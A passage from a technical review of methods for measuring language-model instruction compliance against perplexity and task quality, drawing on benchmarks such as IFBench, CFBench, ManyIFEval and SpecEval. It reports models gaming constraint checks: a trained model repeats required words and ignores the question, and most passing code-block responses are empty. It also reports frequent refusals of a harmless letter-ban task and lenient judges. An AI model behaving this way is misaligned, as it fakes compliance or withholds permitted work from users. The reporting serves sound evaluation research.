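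The probes did best on the easy test, though they had the advantage of training on labelled examples. On the hard test they were little better than chance. If the scores of compliant and violating responses follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of compliant responses would catch 31% of violations at an AUROC of 0.60 and 62% at 0.79. The 0.79 was the best probe result, and it was for the most obvious kind of violation.

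### Tests on newer models

No later study seems to have tested self-perplexity as a sign of broken instructions, so the direct evidence comes only from small models now two to three years old. The closest newer test measured the perplexity of the prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten variants of each IFEval prompt and tried to predict, before generation, which ones a model would follow. For each of two models, they used 600 prompts that the model had followed and 600 that it had not.

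| Signal | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

A familiar-looking prompt was therefore no more likely to produce a compliant response. The probe results may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's best-performing layer using the same prompts they used for the comparison. They still consider the probes far from reliable.

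### Word bans that shorten answers

One possible reason models struggle with some constraints is that good compliant text is improbable. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this explanation for a different kind of failure, in which the model usually obeys the instruction but gives a much worse answer. They asked seven instruction-tuned models ordinary questions with a small added restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". GPT-4o rated the restricted answers 17% to 48% less comprehensive than unrestricted ones. With commas banned, the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

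The models could often do better in two steps. When the researchers let a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer without the banned item, it kept much more of the original length. They then measured the perplexity of all three kinds of answer under the base version of each model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length kept, one step | 49% | 52% | 13% |
| Length kept, two steps | 96% | 91% | 59% |
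| Perplexity, no restriction | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity, one step | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Perplexity, two steps | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

For Qwen and Llama, the short answers had higher perplexity than the full rewrites, so these models were not simply producing more predictable wording. Llama's rewrites were almost as predictable as its unrestricted answers, so improbable wording probably did not cause its answers to shrink. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from how tuned models plan their answers. Base models showed only small and inconsistent effects under the same restrictions.

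The perplexity evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Mistral's short answers were more predictable than its rewrites, contrary to the researchers' general claim about the models. Qwen's rewrites were also much less predictable than its unrestricted answers, so improbable wording may be part of the problem for that model. Each model was tested on only 20 pairs of prompt and restriction, so a difference such as 5.6 versus 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

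Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less preceding text to work from, so the short answers may score worse because of their length alone. But they are much more probable as whole texts. If Qwen's unrestricted answer had 500 tokens, its short answer would have about 65 tokens and a total loss of 112 nats, while the rewrite would have 295 tokens and a total loss of 481 nats. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against a preference for predictable wording but does not rule out a preference for short answers.

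The other evidence for a planning failure is a probe that predicted response length before generation, explaining 51–94% of the variation. But the researchers tested it on prompts with and without the restrictions, so it could have predicted much of the length just by detecting a restriction. That would also explain why it worked best on the models whose answers shrank most. The success of the two-step method is more convincing because it shows that the models could write longer answers that obeyed the restriction.

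### The probability of the forbidden word

When an instruction bans a word, one can measure the probability of that word instead of the perplexity of the whole response. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of word bans described earlier, measured this probability in Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___", where the banned word is "beans".

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Violation rate with the ban |
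|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The paper does not give an AUROC, but these figures imply one of about 0.76 if one treats prompts in the same row as tied. This is much better than self-perplexity's 0.43 to 0.48 on IFEval, although the two tests are not directly comparable. One-word answers are far simpler, and most of the prompts fall in the top or bottom row, which makes them easier to separate.

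The probability without the ban can't explain why the model obeys some bans on very likely words and ignores others. In the bottom row of the table, the model's most probable answer with the ban was the forbidden word for 438 prompts and something else for 465. Without the ban, the forbidden word's first token had almost the same average probability in both groups, 0.94 and 0.93. With the ban, the average fell only to 0.86 in the first group but to 0.22 in the second. The probability with the ban therefore separates the groups much better, though partly by definition, because the researchers grouped the prompts by the model's most probable answer with the ban.

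These averages also show how a violation can have the lowest perplexity of any response. If the forbidden word is a single token with a probability of 0.86, an answer consisting of that word has a perplexity of 1.16. Other answers share the remaining 0.14, so a compliant one-token answer has a perplexity of at least 7.1. On prompts where the ban works and the forbidden word has a probability of 0.22, a compliant one-token answer has a perplexity of at least 1.28, which is still higher than the violation's. A reviewer who checked only high-perplexity answers would therefore skip the violation.

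The same thing may have happened when Farajidizaji and Raina told models to give a wrong answer and the models gave the right one anyway. An answer that a model has learned well is likely to have a high probability even when the prompt forbids it. They calculated the failure rate from the answers alone, so it can't confirm this.

The probability of a forbidden word is less useful for other constraints. A response can exceed a 100-word limit even when no single word in it is forbidden and every token is a natural continuation of the text before it. A response that leaves out a required keyword also contains no forbidden word. Predicting these violations requires the probability that the whole response will be too long or will never include the keyword. The simplest way to estimate that probability is to generate several responses and count how many violate the constraint.

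When a program can check the constraint, estimating the model's uncertainty is unnecessary. Dong and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and assumed that a program could pick out a compliant one. They counted a success only if the model produced at least one compliant response for each of the ten variants of a prompt. Success rates rose significantly with more attempts and levelled off at about 12 attempts. With three attempts per prompt, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 had higher success rates than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the best open model in the study, had with one.

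## Evaluations that report compliance and predictive fit together

IFEval is now too easy and too familiar to be the only test of compliance. Newer benchmarks cover unfamiliar constraints, long lists of constraints and written rules of behaviour. None of those described here measures predictive fit, so researchers who want to compare it with compliance also need to measure perplexity on the same checkpoints.

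### Unfamiliar constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) reports that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score over 80% on IFEval, and that most models overfit to its 25 instruction types. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new instruction types that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Each of its 300 prompts adds one or two of these to a request from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Newer models may do much better than these mid-2025 results.

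The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning, using the constraint checkers to assign rewards. The results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, show why compliance scores should be reported with a measure of general response quality, such as AlpacaEval 2.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for compliance | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
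| Rewarded for compliance and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In one example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires a minimum length and several specific words. The trained model ignores the shop and repeats the required words in bold, over and over. Judge perplexity would probably not catch this either, since repetition lowers it.

The version in the last row received an extra point when a compliant response also scored well with a second model that predicts human preferences, and lost half a point when it did not. This restored most of the quality but lost most of the gain on IFBench. Its figures come from 1,100 training steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

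### Checklists and priorities

Many real constraints have no simple program to check them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, collected 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of 4.24 constraints each, covering content, length, style, format and six other categories. Each prompt has a checklist, and GPT-4o judges every item separately. The benchmark then reports three scores:

- the average share of constraints that a response satisfies;
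- the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, which is the compliance rate;
- a priority score, which treats some requirements as primary and the rest as secondary.

Under the priority score, a response fails if it misses any primary requirement. If it meets them all, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × the share of secondary requirements met, and it passes if that score is above 0.8. With three secondary requirements, a response can miss one and still pass (0.83), but not two (0.67). The threshold reflects feedback about how much users tolerate.

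| Model | Constraints satisfied | Compliance rate | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 86.7% | 58.9% | 70.5% |

The priority score is probably closest to what a user cares about, but it isn't a compliance rate because it counts some responses that break a constraint as passing. CFBench also includes 227 deliberately contradictory constraints. Unless the checklist specifies which of two conflicting constraints takes priority, no response can satisfy both, and even a perfect model would score below 100%.

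Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's priority scores with ratings from three experts and found a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement is fairly good, but they measured it on the output of one small model.

*VerIF* (2025) reports a compliance rate of 72.0% on CFBench for a model whose training rewards came from both code checks and a model judge. Training without the code checks lowered the model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2% but barely changed its CFBench score, which was 73.0%. Training without the judge lowered CFBench to 59.0% and IFEval to 74.7%. A model can therefore get much worse at one kind of constraint but not the other, so an IFEval score is a poor substitute for a test of constraints on style or content.

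### Many constraints at once

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built ManyIFEval from 216 of IFEval's tasks. Each task appears ten times, with one to ten compatible instructions, so only the number of instructions changes. All ten models they tested did worse as the number of instructions rose.

Nobody can test every combination of instructions, so the researchers also tried to predict the compliance rate p from a limited sample. They compared simple estimators, a beta-binomial model (which lets the success rate vary between responses) and logistic regression. The last of these can use the number of instructions as its only input:

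ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × number of instructions

With invented values of 3 for a and −0.4 for b, the predicted compliance rate is 93% for one instruction, 73% for five and 27% for ten. On the benchmark, this kind of model predicted compliance on unseen combinations of instructions with an error of about 10%. When fitted on up to nine instructions, it predicted the results for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 samples were enough for these predictions. But the formula predicts the same rate for five easy instructions as for five hard ones, so a developer with a particular set of rules should still test that set.

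Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, in combinations of one to twelve. Programs check all of them. The table shows overall results for five of the models:

| Model | Constraints satisfied | Compliance rate | Constraints at which compliance first falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
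| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Gemini satisfied fewer individual constraints than Llama but met every constraint in a prompt three times as often. Vasileva attributes such contrasts to differences in how strongly each model's failures cluster in the same responses. Part of the contrast arises because prompts with many constraints count for more in the individual-constraint rate.

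She describes failures as nearly independent, and the average correlation between pairs of constraints is only 0.067, but small correlations add up over many constraints. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 41% of them individually and complied fully 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent within each model, the published pass rates would imply average full compliance of about 1.5%, so multiplying individual pass rates can underestimate full compliance severalfold. Refusals and unfinished answers, which fail many constraints at once, presumably explain some of the clustering.

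The output limit also affects rankings. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Comparisons of checkpoints should hold this limit and the temperature constant.

### Refusals and empty compliance

A failed check doesn't always mean that a model tried to comply and slipped. Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures on one constraint, a ban on a particular letter:

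| Kind of failure | All models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter appears in an attempted answer | 4,022 | 50 | 511 |
| Model refuses, and the refusal contains the letter | 989 | 443 | 0 |
| Model restates the rule, using the letter | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in handling capitals | 46 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama failed almost equally often, but Llama had ten times as many genuine violations. A refusal should still count as a failure because the user gets no essay. But refusals and violations need different remedies, and a developer who saw only the totals would not know which one to apply.

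Vasileva's classifier looks for restated rules by searching for phrases such as "avoiding the letter" near the violation, within the first 150 characters of a response. The count depends on how broad the search is. The first version found 8 cases and a wider one found 114, while the final table lists 210.

Some passes are just as misleading. One constraint requires code blocks, and 82.4% of the responses that passed contained empty ones. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, the figure was 100%. A stricter checker would fix this case, but it is hard to anticipate every shortcut, so a separate check on the task itself is useful.

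### Written rules of behaviour

AI developers also publish documents that set rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against three of these documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each rule, GPT-4.1 proposed situations in which a model might break it and turned them into prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, or 2,360 in total, and a judge model decided whether each response followed the rule.

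Their main measure has each company's model judge its own responses against the company's rules. Anthropic's model followed its rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers describe the gaps as up to 20%. The companies' rules make different demands, and Google's were written in 2022 for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, so these percentages don't rank the companies by good behaviour. The researchers also chose prompts that produced a range of good and bad responses, which means the results don't estimate how often models break rules in ordinary use.

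OpenAI has since published its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Two or more haiku would break the rule.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the rules, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in this case. It scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. With 596 prompts, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up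 in real use. The prompts also cover only simple, everyday situations, not attempts to trick the model.

Both tests depend on model judges, which can pass responses that break a rule or fail responses that follow it. In SpecEval, judges marked models as breaking OpenAI's rule on imminent harm for explaining how to perform CPR. The rule calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges applied it literally even though CPR could save a life. The wording of the rule was arguably as much at fault as the judges.

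Leniency may be a bigger problem with long lists of constraints. On ManyIFEval prompts with five instructions, 57.4% of responses complied according to programmatic checks, but GPT-4o as a judge passed 81.5%. It must have passed at least 56% of the responses that broke an instruction. Harada and colleagues found that this inflation grew with the number of instructions. Judges have improved since GPT-4o, but a new judge's accuracy still needs to be checked.

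A judge might also favour its own responses, and GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the best-scoring model in OpenAI's test. In SpecEval, averaging the verdicts of three companies' models changed the main scores very little, which is somewhat reassuring.

If people have labelled a sample of responses, an evaluator can correct for the judge's errors:

true violation rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

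Suppose a judge detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses. If it flags 8% of a model's responses, the estimated violation rate is (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 4%. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's responses as on the labelled ones. Guo and Wolfe also used human-labelled responses, to find mistakes in their grading notes.

### Perplexity on key tokens

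One way to improve perplexity as a measure is to score only the tokens that matter. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for long documents. They found that ordinary perplexity on such documents had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a test of long-context tasks.

Their measure, LongPPL, uses a reference model to find the tokens that require distant context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the procedure. The reference model scores each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a short piece of it. A token is a key token if

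- its loss is clearly lower with the full text, and
- its loss with the full text is not too high.

LongPPL is then the perplexity of the model under study on the key tokens alone.

One could adapt this to constraints by scoring a compliant response with and without the instruction in the prompt. Suppose 5 tokens in a 500-token response depend on the instruction, and two checkpoints differ only in the probability they give each of those tokens, 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their ordinary reference perplexities differ by 0.6%, while their key-token perplexities are 1.11 and 2.00.

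This would probably work best for instructions that require something, such as a closing phrase. A banned word is harder to handle, because a compliant response doesn't contain it. In the toy model from the first section, removing "your" raises the probability of "all" only from 0.44 to 0.52, which might be too small a change to make "all" a key token.

Short lists of key tokens also make the score unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* excludes texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because the results were sometimes extremely large. Many constraints affect fewer tokens than that, so an evaluator would have to pool key tokens from many responses.

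LongPPL is not always better than ordinary perplexity. In a comparison of ways to write out reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. LongPPL corrects for long context, and these texts were short, so there was little to correct. No one seems to have tested a version designed for constraints.

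### Compliant and violating pairs

Another approach compares two responses to the same prompt that are nearly identical, except that one breaks the constraint:

margin = ln p(compliant response) − ln p(violating response)

The two texts in a closely matched pair share most of their wording, so most of the wording's effect on the margin cancels. In the mathematical section, model B violated the constraint far more often than model A but had better perplexity because of a 10-nat advantage in wording. Most of that advantage would disappear from the margin in such a pair.

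The cancellation is exact only up to the first word that differs. Suppose a prompt forbids "your", and the pair is "Thanks for all the help" and "Thanks for all your help". If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "your" 0.1, the compliant word's log probability is higher by 1.10 nats. If the model then gives "help" a probability of 0.2 after "the" and 0.5 after "your", the margin for the whole sentence falls to 0.18 nats. The first figure better reflects generation, where the model produces "the" or "your" before the rest of the sentence.

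Pairs of responses that differ only in whether they comply take work to produce. Pyatkin and colleagues collected compliant and violating responses to 31,751 prompts by sampling from five models and checking the responses with code. These pairs are useful for training, but the two responses may come from different models and differ in many ways besides compliance. Heo and colleagues came closer by having GPT-4 write responses with one required word missing. However, their analysis compared scores across different prompts, and comparing within each prompt would remove a lot of irrelevant variation.

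A good margin doesn't guarantee compliance. Mahesh's model was preference-trained on pairs like these and still wrote compliant sentences only 4.51% of the time, because both responses in a pair can be very improbable. Length limits cause a different problem. Cutting a 101-word response to 100 words makes it compliant, but shorter texts usually have higher probability, so the margin may be positive even if the limit has no effect on the model's predictions.

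### Sampling and confidence intervals

The most direct measure is still to generate responses and count the violations. Its main weakness is random error, which is easy to calculate. If a model violates a constraint with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

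With zero violations in 300 responses, the bound is 0.99%. For zero violations in n responses, it is approximately 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a violation.

The 300 responses should answer 300 different prompts. Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any attempt complied. This improved compliance by at most 22 to 24 points, while independent attempts would have improved it by 51 to 54. The models tended to repeat their failures on a given prompt. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts therefore provide less information than one response to each of 300 prompts. In the worst case, where all ten responses to a prompt succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the violation rate after zero violations is 9.5%.

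The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Finding zero violations on polite, everyday requests is weak evidence of how the model will behave when users try to provoke a violation.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a developer has saved three checkpoints while training a model to follow instructions and wants to release one. All the numbers in this example are invented. The checkpoints share a tokenizer, and the developer measures four things:

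- **Bits per byte** on a fixed collection of recent articles that were not in the training data.
- **Reference perplexity** on 300 compliant responses that people wrote and checked, one for each test prompt.
- **Compliance** on the same 300 prompts, with code checking every constraint. The temperature is 0.7 and the limit is 4,096 tokens for all checkpoints.
- **Task quality**, meaning the share of responses that do what the user asked. The judge sees the prompt without its constraints, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison of quality and compliance.

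The developer also counts the responses that both comply and do the task, which are the useful ones.

| Checkpoint | Bits per byte | Reference perplexity | Compliant | Task done | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 231 (77%) | 270 (90%) | 213 (71%) |
| Step 2,000 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 264 (88%) | 264 (88%) | 237 (79%) |
| Step 3,000 | 0.84 | 3.3 | 285 (95%) | 210 (70%) | 198 (66%) |

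Step 3,000 has the highest compliance, but 87 of its 285 compliant responses don't do the task, compared with 27 such responses at step 2,000. These responses might be empty code blocks, strings of required words, or refusals short enough to stay within every limit.

One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. If raw compliance is one of those measures, no checkpoint dominates step 3,000, because it has the highest compliance rate. If the developer replaces raw compliance with the share of useful responses, step 2,000 is better than step 3,000 on every measure, so step 3,000 can be discarded.

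Neither of the other two is better on every measure. Step 1,000 predicts ordinary text better, while step 2,000 predicts compliant responses better and produces more useful ones. The difference in task quality, 90% against 88%, is well within random error.

The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of useful responses are 66–76% at step 1,000 and 74–83% at step 2,000. They overlap slightly, but comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt shows more clearly whether they differ. For example, 39 prompts might succeed only at step 2,000 and 15 only at step 1,000. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tests.

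The choice then depends on what the model is for. Moving from step 1,000 to step 2,000 raises the share of useful responses by 8 percentage points but worsens predictive fit by 0.02 bits per byte. A developer building an assistant will almost certainly accept that tradeoff, but one who also uses the model to score or compress text might not.

Combining the measures into one score would hide this decision in the choice of weights. If compliance has three times the weight of task quality, step 3,000 scores highest, with 88.75 against 88 for step 2,000 and 80.25 for step 1,000, although it has the fewest useful responses. With equal weights, step 2,000 scores highest. Adding bits per byte would require another arbitrary weight, since there is no natural way to convert between bits and broken rules.

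In *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) similarly object to rating machine translation on a single scale of quality, because it leaves developers unaware of different types of error. They recommend adding detectors, programs that each look for one kind of violation and rarely raise a false alarm. One of theirs checks units of measurement, and their example is a translation that told German readers to stay six metres apart instead of six feet. Such detectors miss some violations, so the rates they produce are best read as minimums.

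Rare but serious violations need to be reported separately. Suppose every prompt in the example also contains a password that the model must not reveal, and none of the checkpoints reveals it. The upper bound on each checkpoint's leak rate is about 1%, so the developer can't tell from this test which is safest. At a rate of 1%, a service that answers a million such requests a day would leak the password 10,000 times a day. The developer would need a much larger test of that one rule, preferably with users who try to extract the password.

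### What each measure costs

The table assumes 300 prompts and responses of about 500 tokens. Scoring an existing response takes one pass through the model, while generating one takes a step for every token.

| Measure | Work for each checkpoint | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | One pass over the fixed text | The text rarely contains instructions |
| Reference perplexity | 300 passes, after people write the responses | Differences in wording outweigh compliance |
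| Key-token perplexity | 300 passes, plus 600 by the reference model, once | Bans, and responses with few key tokens |
| Compliant and violating pairs | 600 passes, after people write the pairs | Length limits, and violations unlike those in the pairs |
| Compliance, checked by code | About 150,000 generated tokens | Empty compliance and very rare violations |
| Compliance, checked by a judge | The same, plus 300 to 1,500 verdicts | Lenient or overly literal judges |
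| Task quality | 300 verdicts on the same responses | Judges that prefer a certain style |

The evaluator must also choose how to average reference perplexity across responses. UK AISI's Inspect software can weight every token equally or every response equally. If a 100-token response has a perplexity of 4 and a 900-token response has a perplexity of 2, the average is 2.14 with equal weight per token and 2.83 with equal weight per response. Equal weight per response makes more sense alongside a compliance rate, which also counts each response once.

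The first four measures require the model's probabilities for text that it did not write. Inspect can currently obtain these only through vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker, two systems for running models. If a closed model returns only text, an outside evaluator can measure compliance and task quality but cannot compute the model's perplexity.
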